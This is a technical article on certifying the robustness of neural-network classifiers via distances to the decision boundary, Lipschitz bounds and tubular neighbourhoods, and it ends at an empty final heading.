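# Robustness certificates from distance bounds that hold only near the decision boundary

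## Distance to the decision boundary as a measure of robustness

A robustness certificate is a radius around one input of a classifier within which the classifier's prediction provably stays the same. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed number of classes, and most current ones are neural networks trained on examples. Interest in certificates grew out of the discovery that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input can flip a network's answer. For many networks, these changes are too small to see or hear. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace this discovery to two groups working independently in 2013 and 2014. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but those without a proof have tended to withstand existing attacks only until somebody found a stronger one or tuned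 an old one better.

The mathematics starts from the classifier's scores. Given an input x (a list of n numbers, for instance pixel values), the network computes one score per class, F₁(x), …, F_C(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. The decision boundary B is the set of inputs at which the top two scores are equal. With two classes a single score f = F₁ − F₂ is enough. Its sign gives the prediction, and B is the set where f(x) = 0. An adversarial perturbation is a vector δ for which x + δ gets a different prediction from x. The boundary distance d(x) is the Euclidean distance from x to the nearest point of B:

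d(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ with x + δ in B,

where ‖δ‖ is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

This distance is also the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, give the argument for a continuous score. Suppose δ carries x right across the boundary. Then f has one sign at x and the opposite sign at x + δ, so it must equal zero somewhere on the segment between them, and that point lies closer to x. The smallest perturbation therefore ends on the boundary itself. (They count a tie between the top scores as no trustworthy prediction, so merely reaching the boundary already counts as a change.)

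The distance d(x) is therefore the largest possible certificate. Every radius up to d(x) is valid, because a perturbation shorter than d(x) cannot reach the boundary and so cannot change the prediction. A ball of any larger radius contains at least one boundary point, so a guarantee for that radius is false.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be incorrect. If the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the ball. Certifying correctness would require the true answer at the moment of prediction, as Brau and colleagues note in the tutorial. Evaluations therefore combine stability and correctness in certified accuracy, which at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least ε. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of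 those 90 have certificates of 0.25 or more, its certified accuracy at 0.25 is 60 per cent. The true share of correct and stable predictions may be higher, since some of the other 30 may also be stable to that radius even though no one has proved it.

### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on d(x). If x̃ is an input with a different prediction, the boundary passes between x and x̃, so d(x) ≤ ‖x − x̃‖. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a well-known fast attack. The attack replaces the difference between two scores by its linear approximation at the current point, jumps to where that approximation equals zero, and repeats until the prediction changes, typically after about three steps. It does not guarantee that the final perturbation is the smallest possible. According to Brau and colleagues (2023),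 slower and more careful attacks, which minimise the length of the perturbation, also lack this guarantee and have no bound on how far they overshoot d(x).

This matters when attack distances are used in place of the true distance d(x). *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022), for example, measures a model's robustness on a group of inputs as the share that the model classifies correctly and whose attack distance exceeds a threshold. An attack distance is never less than d(x), so this share can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it.

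A certificate must be a lower bound on d(x), which requires a proof covering every perturbation up to the stated size. It is sound if it never exceeds d(x), and tight if it is close to d(x). A radius of zero is sound at every input but too loose to be useful. An attack distance may be very close to d(x) but still fails as a certificate because it is an upper bound.

### The affine case

For one kind of classifier the exact distance is available in closed form. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with w a fixed vector and b a number. The boundary is then a flat hyperplane, and

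d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whose absolute value is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a δ of length at least |f(x)|/‖w‖. A step of exactly that length, parallel to w and towards the boundary, brings the score to zero.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the score at x = (4, 2) is 12 + 8 − 5 = 15. Since ‖w‖ = 5, the distance to the boundary is d(x) = 15/5 = 3. The nearest boundary point is (2.2, −0.4), where the score is 6.6 − 1.6 − 5 = 0. An attacker who changes only the first coordinate must move it from 4 to −1, which gives an upper bound of 5 on the distance. A method that returned a lower bound of 2 would be sound but not tight. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 150 but leaves the distance at 3, because the boundary does not move. A high score therefore does not show that a point is robust unless we also know how fast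 the score can fall.

Even this formula can fail on a real computer, because computers round real numbers and the computed radius can come out slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited this in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*. They searched among the rounded values just inside the computed radius and flipped predictions there, with success rates above 50 per cent on random linear classifiers. The length of the perturbation was also rounded in those tests, and when they used a rigorous upper limit on the length instead, the success rates were lower but still above zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably help, because the size of the error depends on the data and the model. Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed upper and lower limits through every operation.

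### Why the exact distance is hard to compute

Many neural networks are piecewise affine. A ReLU network consists of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. A unit is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. When the state of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to an affine function on a flat-sided region of inputs. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the affine formula gives d(x) exactly if x lies closer to the decision hyperplane of its own region than to the region's edge. Otherwise the nearest boundary point may lie in another region, and N units allow up to 2^N combinations of states.

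Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input in a given box whose output meets a given set of linear conditions is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Their proof encodes formulas of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, as networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them. To show that a solution is easy to check, the original proof uses an input as the evidence, but it does not show that a suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active and inactive units. Fixing that list leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, so the hard part is choosing the states of the units. The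 problem stays hard even for networks with one layer and a single output.

Certification requires the reverse, a proof that no input in the region changes the prediction, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that this problem is coNP-complete. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, not all hard cases depend on delicately tuned weights. Even after random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ is added to every weight, no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time on every network. The theorem is about worst-case networks and leaves open whether typical trained ones are easier.

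Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, cite the NP-completeness result only for the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single entry. Their algorithm, GeoCert, also handles Euclidean distance. It starts in the region containing x and keeps a list of the walls of the regions explored so far, ordered by distance from x. It repeatedly takes the nearest wall from the list. If that wall lies on the decision boundary, its distance is d(x) and the search ends. If not, the algorithm adds the walls of the region behind it to the list. The distance reached so far is always a lower bound on d(x), so the search can stop early, but the worst-case running time is still poor.

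The Reluplex experiments give an idea of how long these checks take. Katz and colleagues checked five points on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five input numbers and 300 ReLU units, using the ℓ∞ norm. Confirming a radius of 0.01 took seconds in the quickest cases, while confirming 0.1 at one point took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. Repeating the check at different radii also brackets the distance to the decision boundary, which for one point was between 0.025 and 0.05.

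There are several ways around the problem. Complete verifiers remain slow in the worst case but try to settle most combinations of unit states without checking them individually. Verification tools now compete every year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent contest. Incomplete verifiers replace the network's exact constraints with looser ones that are easier to solve, so they sometimes fail to confirm a radius that is safe. Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, the majority vote of the original over noisy copies of the input, and does so only with high probability. Lipschitz methods need only a limit on how fast the scores can change.

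### The Lipschitz-margin certificate

A score function F has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the vector of scores by more than L times that distance:

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

Let y be the predicted class at x, and let the margin M(x) be the gap between its score and the runner-up's. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turn these two numbers into a certificate. A perturbation δ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖. The gap between the winner and a rival closes fastest if the movement is shared equally between them, with the winner falling by L‖δ‖/√2 and the rival rising by the same amount. The gap then shrinks by √2·L‖δ‖, and no perturbation of that size can do worse. So M(x + δ) ≥ M(x) − √2·L‖δ‖, which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below M(x)/(√2·L). Hence

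d(x) ≥ M(x) / (√2·L).

For a binary classifier with a single score f, the factor √2 disappears and the bound is |f(x)|/L. In the affine case, L = ‖w‖ and the bound is exact. For other classifiers the bound is generally not tight, but it is sound for every input, at any distance from the boundary. Once L is known, computing the bound takes a single run of the network.

The tutorial by Brau and colleagues gives an example of what happens when L is large. They tested a ResNet-56, a standard image network, on a picture from CIFAR-10, a common collection of small colour photographs. The network's margin at the picture was 10.2, but moving in the direction in which the margin falls fastest, they reached the boundary at a distance of about 0.07. The margin therefore falls by roughly 146 per unit of distance on average, and L must be at least about 100. A second network, built to have L = 1, had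 a margin of only 0.34 at the same picture. Its certified radius was about 0.24, so its prediction provably stays the same out to more than three times the distance at which the first network's prediction changes.

The weak point is the constant L. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing it exactly for a ReLU network is NP-hard, and that even approximating it is NP-hard for networks of three or more layers. In practice, people multiply upper bounds for the individual layers, which gives a valid bound on L but usually one that is far too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the effect on a small convolutional network with ordinary training. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation found by DeepFool was 0.97, about 80 times as large. By their estimate, multiplying layer by layer inflates the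 constant about 40-fold. Using one constant for the whole input space rather than a local one adds another factor of 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 remains between the local certificate and the attack. This breakdown is approximate because they could only estimate the true constants from the largest gradients they found. When they trained the network for large certificates instead, the layer-by-layer inflation fell from about 40 to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

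Errors in L can also make a certificate unsound. The power method, a common procedure for estimating a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below. The tutorial specifically warns that stopping it early gives too small an L and therefore too large a radius.

The Lipschitz certificate is loose partly because it assumes, at every input, the steepest slope the score could have anywhere. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, instead use the slope at x itself and a proven limit K on how fast the gradient can change. For a binary score with f(x) > 0 and a gradient of length g at x, the score after a perturbation of length r is at least f(x) − g·r − K·r²/2. This bound reaches zero at r = (√(g² + 2K·f(x)) − g)/K, which is the certified radius. As K shrinks towards zero, the radius approaches f(x)/g, the affine formula. The radius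 is larger than the Lipschitz one if the curvature is small enough, but computing it still requires a proven K for the network.

The 2023 paper by Brau and colleagues also relies on the gradient at x, and guarantees a limit on the error, but only for some inputs. Their method follows the gradient direction from x until the score reaches zero. Like any attack, this gives an upper bound on d(x). They prove that within a band around a sufficiently regular boundary, called a tubular neighbourhood, the distance found is at most a known multiple of d(x), so dividing by that factor gives a lower bound. The proof holds only inside this band, and whether an input lies there depends on d(x), the quantity being estimated, so it is not obvious how useful the lower bound is as a certificate.

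## The tubular neighbourhood of a boundary and when it exists

For a radius σ > 0, the tubular neighbourhood Ωσ, or tube, is the set of all inputs whose boundary distance is less than σ:

Ωσ = {x : d(x) < σ}.

The band Ωr exists for every boundary and every radius r. In a wide band, however, some inputs may have more than one nearest boundary point, and the theory of Brau and colleagues needs exactly one. The reach of the boundary, which Herbert Federer introduced in 1959, is the largest r for which every input in Ωr has a single nearest boundary point. Dal Poz Kouřimská, Lieutier and Wintraecken (2024), in *A free lunch*, describe it equivalently as the distance between the boundary and its medial axis, the set of points with more than one nearest boundary point.

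Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, use balls to measure how sharply a boundary bends. At each boundary point, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there and fits inside that side's class region. Their measure is the smallest radius of all these balls, which equals the reach when the boundary is smooth and closed.

### An ellipse with reach 0.5

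A two-dimensional score will serve as the running example:

f(x, y) = x²/4 + y² − 1.

Its boundary is an ellipse 4 units wide and 2 units high, with negative scores inside and positive scores outside. A sharp bend or a bottleneck can limit the reach of such a curve. The sharpness of a bend is measured by the radius of curvature, which is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point. A bottleneck is a straight segment that meets the curve at a right angle at both ends. Platt and Sánchez Galán (2025), in *Lower bounds for the reach and applications*, quote a theorem that the reach equals the smallest radius of curvature or half the length of the shortest bottleneck, whichever is less. The ellipse's radius of curvature ranges from 0.5 at its tips, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), to 4 at its top and bottom. Its shortest bottleneck is its vertical axis, which has length 2, so the reach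 is min(1, 0.5) = 0.5.

We can watch uniqueness fail by moving an input (x₀, 0) from the right-hand tip towards the centre. The squared distance from this input to a boundary point with horizontal coordinate u is (u − x₀)² + 1 − u²/4, which is smallest at u = 4x₀/3 if the ellipse extends that far. It does so when x₀ is below 1.5, and the input then has two nearest points,

(4x₀/3, ±√(1 − 4x₀²/9)), both at distance √(1 − x₀²/3).

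At x₀ = 1.2, the nearest boundary points are (1.6, 0.6) and (1.6, −0.6), at distance 0.72, while the tip is 0.8 away. As x₀ rises to 1.5, the two points merge at the tip and the distance falls to 0.5, which is the reach. From x₀ = 1.5 to the edge, the tip is the only nearest point.

The tips determine the reach of the whole ellipse. *Heat content asymptotics for sets with positive reach* (2025) defines a local reach at each boundary point, the radius of the largest ball around it in which every point has a unique nearest boundary point, and takes the smallest local value as the reach. The local reach is 1 at the top of the ellipse and 0.5 at the tips. A single sharp bend in a classifier's boundary can narrow the tube everywhere in the same way, even if the bend is far from any realistic input.

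### Unique nearest points and the direction to the boundary

Brau and colleagues build on a theorem by Ambrosio and Mantegazza. If the boundary B is a smooth surface and compact (closed and bounded), there is a radius σ₀ > 0 such that every x in the tube of radius σ₀ has exactly one nearest boundary point, π(x). Within this tube d is differentiable everywhere except on B itself, and

∇d(x) = (x − π(x)) / ‖x − π(x)‖.

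This gradient has length 1 and points directly away from π(x). Moving in that direction increases the distance to the boundary at the fastest possible rate, one unit per unit travelled.

The distance d is differentiable at a point off the boundary exactly when that point has a unique nearest boundary point. *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (2026) contains a short proof. When x moves in some direction, d changes at the smallest of the rates at which the distances to its nearest points change. With one nearest point, that rate is a linear function of the direction, so a gradient exists, but with two the rate is not linear. From (1.2, 0) in the ellipse, moving up brings the upper nearest point closer at a rate of 0.83, and moving down brings the lower one closer at the same rate. The distance falls in both directions, which no single gradient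 can describe. According to *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning* (2022), the reach is at least r exactly when d is continuously differentiable at all points with 0 < d < r.

The score's gradient at π(x) lies along the same line. Moving along the boundary leaves f at zero, so ∇f(π(x)) is perpendicular to the boundary. The segment from π(x) to x must be perpendicular to it as well. If the segment leaned to one side, sliding π(x) slightly that way along the boundary would bring it closer to x, and it would not have been the nearest point. At each point a smooth boundary has only one perpendicular line, so the two directions are parallel. Brau and colleagues derive this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimising a quantity under a constraint. They also settle the sign: since π(x) is the nearest boundary point, the score keeps one sign all the way from x to π(x). Hence

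(x − π(x)) / ‖x − π(x)‖ = sgn(f(x)) · ∇f(π(x)) / ‖∇f(π(x))‖,

where sgn(f(x)) is 1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one.

The input x = (1.4, 0.3) lies inside the ellipse, and its nearest boundary point is π(x) = (1.6, 0.6), at distance 0.36. The score's gradient at that boundary point is (0.8, 1.2), which is opposite in direction to the vector from the boundary point to the input, (−0.2, −0.3). In practice we do not know π(x) and can evaluate the gradient only at the input. The gradient there is (0.7, 0.6), about 16 degrees off the direction from the input to π(x).

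### Compactness and non-zero gradients

Brau and colleagues make three assumptions about f: it has derivatives of every order, it is positive everywhere outside some large ball, and its gradient is non-zero at every boundary point. Smoothness and the non-zero gradient make B a smooth surface, and positivity outside the ball keeps it bounded. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions in general, but argue that little is lost by making them.

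Their counterexample for an unbounded boundary is the curve y = sin(x²), the zero set of f(x, y) = y − sin(x²). This score is smooth and its gradient is never zero, but the curve oscillates faster and faster as x grows, crossing the horizontal axis at points such as √π, √(2π) and √(3π). Near x = 17.7, neighbouring crossings are only 0.09 apart and the radius of curvature at the crests is about 0.0008. Both shrink towards zero further out, so no tube of constant radius fits the whole curve. A tube of varying width still exists, as it does around any smooth surface according to *Approximating functions on stratified sets* (2012). Compactness is not always necessary for a constant radius, since a flat hyperplane is unbounded and has infinite reach.

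To fix this, Brau and colleagues use the fact that real inputs lie in a bounded region K, such as the cube of valid pixel values. They add the term ‖x‖²(1 − b(x)) to the score, where b is a smooth bump function that equals 1 on K and 0 outside a larger ball. The term is zero on K, so predictions there do not change. Far from K, it grows with the square of the distance, whereas the score of a network with a finite Lipschitz constant grows at most linearly. The sum is therefore positive far from K, so its decision boundary is bounded.

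Outside K, the repair's extra term can shift the boundary or create new pieces of it, so K should extend beyond the data by more than the tube radius. Otherwise the nearest boundary point to an input might come from the added term rather than the network. The construction also does not prevent the new pieces from bending sharply or containing points of zero gradient. The growth argument does not cover every architecture. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-attention, the central operation in transformers, is in general not Lipschitz, although an added term that grows fast enough would still work.

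If the score's gradient is zero somewhere on the boundary, the boundary may have no tubular neighbourhood. The score x² − y² is zero on two lines that cross at the origin, where its gradient vanishes. Every input (t, 0) with t > 0 is at distance t/√2 from both lines, and t can be arbitrarily small, so the reach is zero. For a smooth score, Sard's theorem implies that adding almost any constant, however small, removes such points from the boundary. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, develop a corresponding condition for ReLU networks and show that almost all of them satisfy it, but the boundary can still have corners.

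A small but nonzero gradient also narrows the tube. Platt and Sánchez Galán use a standard formula for the curvature of the boundary in a given direction, which divides the second derivative of f in that direction by the length of the gradient. At the tip of the ellipse, the second derivative is 2 and the gradient has length 1, so the curvature is 2 and the radius of curvature is 0.5. Their estimates also lead to a lower bound on the reach. Suppose the gradient has length at least ε everywhere on the boundary, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has norm at most k throughout a convex region containing the boundary. Then the reach is at least ε/(2k). For the ellipse, ε = 1 and k = 2, so the bound is 0.25, half the true reach.

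Such a bound is much harder to compute without a formula for ε. Platt and Sánchez Galán cut the region into boxes until each one either provably misses the boundary or has a gradient provably above some minimum. For a circle of radius 1, whose reach is 1, their procedure takes 213 steps and proves only that the reach is at least 0.0625. For a more complicated curve in the plane, the lower bound it proves is about 0.00001. In the basic form of the procedure, each cut replaces one box with 2^N smaller ones, where N is the number of input dimensions, so it is infeasible for an image with hundreds of pixels.

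### Corners in ReLU networks

Smoothness is the assumption that current networks most clearly violate. A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces that can meet at an angle where two of the network's affine regions join (*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, 2026).

A tube can exist with much less smoothness than Brau and colleagues assume. Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues report that a compact boundary surface has positive reach if and only if it is of class C^{1,1}, which means that its perpendicular direction is defined everywhere and turns at a limited rate. Federer stated this condition for graphs of functions, and Lytchak later proved it in general. If the reach is r, the unit perpendiculars at two boundary points differ by at most 1/r times the distance between the points (*Existence of surfaces optimizing geometric and PDE shape functionals under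 reach constraint*, 2022). A straight line that runs smoothly into a circular arc meets the condition, even though the curvature jumps where they join. At a corner the perpendicular itself jumps, so the reach is zero and no tube exists.

Two ReLU units are enough to produce one. The score

f(x, y) = y − max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

equals y − |x|, and its boundary is a V with a right angle at the origin. An input (0, t) above the corner is equally far from both arms, at distance t/√2, for every t > 0. Inputs with two nearest points therefore come arbitrarily close to the boundary.

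Below the V, the corner also breaks the distance estimate along the gradient direction. The point (0.01, −0.1) is about 0.1 from the corner, its nearest boundary point. The gradient there points up and to the left, so a straight path in that direction crosses the vertical axis, then runs parallel to the left arm and never meets the boundary. The same happens if the starting point is scaled towards the origin by any factor, so the estimate fails for this network in every tube, however thin. The error is smaller for a gentler corner. If the arms have slope 1/2, a search that starts just to the right of the axis below the corner finds the boundary at about 1.5 times the true distance, at every scale. Some ReLU boundaries may therefore satisfy a useful error bound even though their reach is zero, but the theorem does not establish this.

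Some weaker notions of reach allow corners. The μ-reach permits several nearest points as long as the directions away from them do not cancel too much. *Persistence-based Modes Inference* (2024) notes that every compact piecewise linear set has a positive μ-reach for some μ > 0. An error bound based on the μ-reach would need a new proof, because Brau and colleagues use the single nearest point π(x) throughout.

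They answer the objection briefly, suggesting that in a practical domain we can regard the network as the quantised version of another function that is smooth and has a non-zero gradient on its boundary. Quantising means rounding to a finite set of values. Such a function plausibly exists, because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs and a smooth function can match any finite list of values.

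But its existence does not guarantee a tube of useful width. Suppose the smooth function replaces a right-angled corner with a circular arc of radius r. The arc misses the corner by about 0.41r, so keeping the gap below 1/255 (one grey level when pixel values run from 0 to 1) requires r to be below about 0.0095. The reach cannot exceed r, and fitting the corner more closely makes it smaller still.

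Gradients are also a problem, because the method evaluates the network's gradient at x, and two functions that agree after rounding can have quite different gradients. An error bound proved for the smooth function therefore may not hold for the distance computed from the network. Rounding doesn't make the network smoother either, and von Berg and colleagues class quantised networks as intrinsically discontinuous. The reply makes it plausible that the theorem applies to some function close to the network, but it does not prove a tube radius for the network itself.

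The objection matters for the networks in the paper's experiments. Brau and colleagues tested two LeNets (small convolutional networks) on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, a ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, and MicronNet, a compact network for recognising traffic signs. They do not state which activation function (the non-linear function inside each unit) these networks used, but the standard ResNet design uses ReLU. The LeNets contain max-pooling, which keeps the largest of four neighbouring values and so can create corners with any activation function.

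Smooth activations remove the corners if the network has no max-pooling or similar operation. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses the softplus function, log(1 + e^{αz})/α, which approaches max(0, z) as α grows. With softplus units, the difference between two class scores is smooth, although taking the maximum over several rival classes can bring corners back. The tube may still be very thin. Replacing both ReLUs in the V-shaped example with softplus rounds the corner to a radius of curvature of 2/α, which is 0.2 for α = 10 and 0.002 for α = 1000. The reach shrinks as a smooth network more closely approximates a ReLU network with corners.

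### Balls around an input and tubes around the data

Local Lipschitz certificates also rely on a neighbourhood, but theirs is a ball around a single input. Hein and Andriushchenko bound how steep the score can be near x. For a binary score and Euclidean distance, choose a radius R and let L_R be the largest gradient norm within distance R of x. Then

d(x) ≥ min(|f(x)| / L_R, R).

This is the Lipschitz certificate |f(x)|/L with a local constant in place of the global one. Because L_R bounds the slope of f only inside the ball, the certificate cannot exceed R. Every choice of R gives a valid certificate, so we can use the largest.

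At the input (1.4, 0.3) in the ellipse, the score is −0.42 and the gradient has length 0.92. Within distance R, the gradient's length can rise by at most 2R, so L_R is at most 0.92 + 2R. The two terms in the minimum are equal at R ≈ 0.28, which is a sound certificate because it is less than the input's true distance of 0.36.

This ball is centred on the input, so unlike membership of the tube, it does not depend on d(x). Hein and Andriushchenko assume continuously differentiable scores, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the guarantee to Lipschitz functions, including ReLU networks, whose scores can have corners. A good upper bound on L_R is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derive one for networks with a single hidden layer and warn that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. In their experiments, the local constants were up to 8 times smaller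 than those from global Lipschitz bounds, which made the certificates correspondingly larger.

Robustness researchers also use the term tubular neighbourhood for a band around the data. Many assume that natural inputs lie on a data manifold, a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider perturbations smaller than the radius of a tube around this manifold, so that every perturbed input has a unique nearest point on it. They bound the probability of an adversarial error by the sum of four terms: the ordinary error rate, the risk from perturbations along the manifold, the risk from perturbations perpendicular to it, and a term for safe inputs with neighbours on the manifold that a perpendicular perturbation can flip. Their tube contains all the data by assumption and its radius does not depend on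 the classifier, whereas the tube around a decision boundary changes with every retraining and may contain none of the data.

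## A distance estimate along the gradient and its two-sided bound

Finding the nearest boundary point means searching in every direction at once. Brau and colleagues search along a single straight line instead. For a binary score f and an input x with f(x) ≠ 0, the line starts at x and runs in the direction

ν(x) = −sgn(f(x)) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖,

in which the score initially moves towards zero as fast as possible. The line-search distance t(x) is the smallest t > 0 for which

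f(x + t·ν(x)) = 0.

t(x) is the distance from x to the first point where the line meets the boundary. If the line never meets the boundary, t(x) has no value.

For an affine score the gradient is the same everywhere, so the line along the gradient meets the boundary at the point π(x) nearest to x, and t(x) = d(x). For other scores the gradient at x usually points slightly to one side of π(x). At the input (1.4, 0.3) in the ellipse, it points about 16 degrees away from π(x). The line along it meets the ellipse near (1.68, 0.54), which gives t = 0.371, while the distance is d = 0.361.

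Whenever t(x) exists, it is at least d(x), because the crossing is a boundary point at distance t(x) from x and no boundary point is closer than d(x). This upper bound on d(x) does not require a smooth boundary or a tube. A lower bound on d(x) requires further assumptions, because the line search covers only one direction and the boundary could pass much closer to x away from that line.

The missing ingredient is a limit on how far t(x) can exceed d(x). If t(x) ≤ ρ·d(x) for a known factor ρ, then

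t(x)/ρ ≤ d(x) ≤ t(x).

Suppose ρ = 1.5 and we want to know whether a prediction is stable to a radius of 0.2. If t(x) is below 0.2, the prediction is not stable to that radius. If t(x) is above 0.3, it is stable, provided the inequality holds at x. If t(x) is between 0.2 and 0.3, the two bounds do not determine whether it is stable.

A real attacker on an image classifier must keep every pixel within its valid range and on one of a fixed number of grey levels. Brau and colleagues ignore both constraints. Dropping them cannot lengthen the smallest perturbation, so the lower bound t(x)/ρ still holds for real images. The upper bound may not hold, because the crossing may lie at pixel values that an image file cannot contain.

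### Ratios on the ellipse

The ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1 shows how t/d changes as an input moves away from the boundary. For an input (x₀, 0) with 0 < x₀ ≤ 1.5, the gradient is horizontal, so the line runs along the axis to the tip (2, 0) and t = 2 − x₀. The true distance, from the earlier formula, is d = √(1 − x₀²/3). The values below follow from these two formulas, not from Brau and colleagues, who do not use this example.

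| x₀ | t | d | t/d | Angle between the line and the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.721 | 1.11 | 56° |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.957 | 1.57 | 80° |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.998 | 1.90 | 88° |

Dividing t by ρ = 1.5 gives 0.53 at x₀ = 1.2, which is a sound lower bound. At x₀ = 0.5 it gives 1.0, which exceeds the true distance of 0.957, so a certificate of that size would be false. We cannot tell from the calculation of t which of these cases we are in.

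The ratio stays below 2 here only because the ellipse is twice as wide as it is high. For an ellipse 20 units wide and 2 high, the ratio at (0.1, 0) is 9.9. At the centre the gradient is zero, so the search has no direction to follow.

Outside the ellipse the search can fail completely. At (3, 1.5) the score is 3.5 and the gradient is (1.5, 3). Moving s times the gradient back towards the ellipse changes the score to

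3.5 − 11.25s + 9.5625s²,

which has no real root. The score falls to about 0.19 and then rises again, so the line passes the ellipse without touching it. The true distance is about 1.60. An algorithm that treated the missing crossing as a very large t(x) would certify a radius far beyond the boundary. Every input outside the ellipse has a unique nearest boundary point, so uniqueness alone does not ensure that the line meets the boundary.

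The estimate is much better close to the boundary. At a distance of 0.36 on the perpendicular through the boundary point (1.6, 0.6), the line is 16 degrees off the shortest route and the ratio is 1.03. At a distance of 0.1, the line is 3 degrees off and the ratio is 1.001. The distance theorem guarantees this behaviour for every input in a sufficiently thin tube. Its proof combines a limit on the angle between the line and the shortest route with a limit on how much the boundary can bend near π(x).

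### The angle lemma

For every angle α between 0 and 90 degrees, there is a radius σ₁(α) > 0 such that, for every x in the tube of that radius, the angle between ∇f(x) and ∇f(π(x)) is less than α.

The shortest route from x to the boundary is parallel to ∇f(π(x)), so the lemma also limits the angle between the search line and that route. Brau and colleagues state informally in their 2022 preprint that this angle shrinks as x gets closer to the boundary.

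The proof uses all the assumptions on f. The gradient is continuous and non-zero on the boundary, and the boundary is compact, so the gradient is also non-zero throughout some closed tube around it. Let u(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ be the gradient scaled to length 1. The closed tube is compact and u is continuous on it, so u is uniformly continuous there. This means that for any ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that u differs by less than ε between any two points in the tube that are less than δ apart.

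It remains to convert ε into an angle. For two vectors u and w of length 1,

u·w = 1 − ‖u − w‖²/2,

and u·w is the cosine of the angle between them. If ‖u − w‖ < ε, the cosine is more than 1 − ε²/2. Choosing ε = √(2 − 2cos α) makes this equal to cos α. For α = 30 degrees, ε is about 0.52. Applying the result to x and π(x), which are d(x) apart, proves the lemma. The radius σ₁(α) must also be small enough for every x in the tube to have a unique nearest boundary point.

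### The thickness lemma

Even a well-aimed line can travel far before reaching the boundary if the boundary curves away from it. The thickness lemma limits this curving near each boundary point. For every β between 0 and 1, there is a radius σ₂(β) > 0 such that, for any boundary point p and any r < σ₂(β), every boundary point within distance r of p is less than βr from the boundary's tangent plane at p.

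A small β therefore means an almost flat boundary. On a circle of radius 1, a point at distance s from p lies s²/2 away from the tangent line at p. The lemma holds on this circle with β = 0.1 for radii up to 0.2, since 0.2²/2 = 0.02 = 0.1 × 0.2.

For a general score, let q be another boundary point. Both f(p) and f(q) are zero, so the linear approximation of f at p gives

(q − p)·∇f(p) = an error that shrinks faster than ‖q − p‖.

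Dividing by the nonzero ‖∇f(p)‖ gives the distance from q to the tangent plane. When q is close enough to p, this distance is less than β‖q − p‖, and so less than βr if ‖q − p‖ < r.

How close q must be to p may depend on p, but the lemma needs one radius for the whole boundary. Brau and colleagues cover the boundary with finitely many balls, each with a radius that works at its centre, and take the smallest of these radii. This leaves a gap because a radius that works at the centre of a ball need not work at the other boundary points inside it. The gap can be closed because f is smooth. Its second derivatives are bounded on any bounded region, so the error in the linear approximation is at most a fixed multiple of ‖q − p‖² at every boundary point. The gradient's length also has a positive minimum on the boundary, so one radius works for every boundary point.

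### Where the line crosses the boundary

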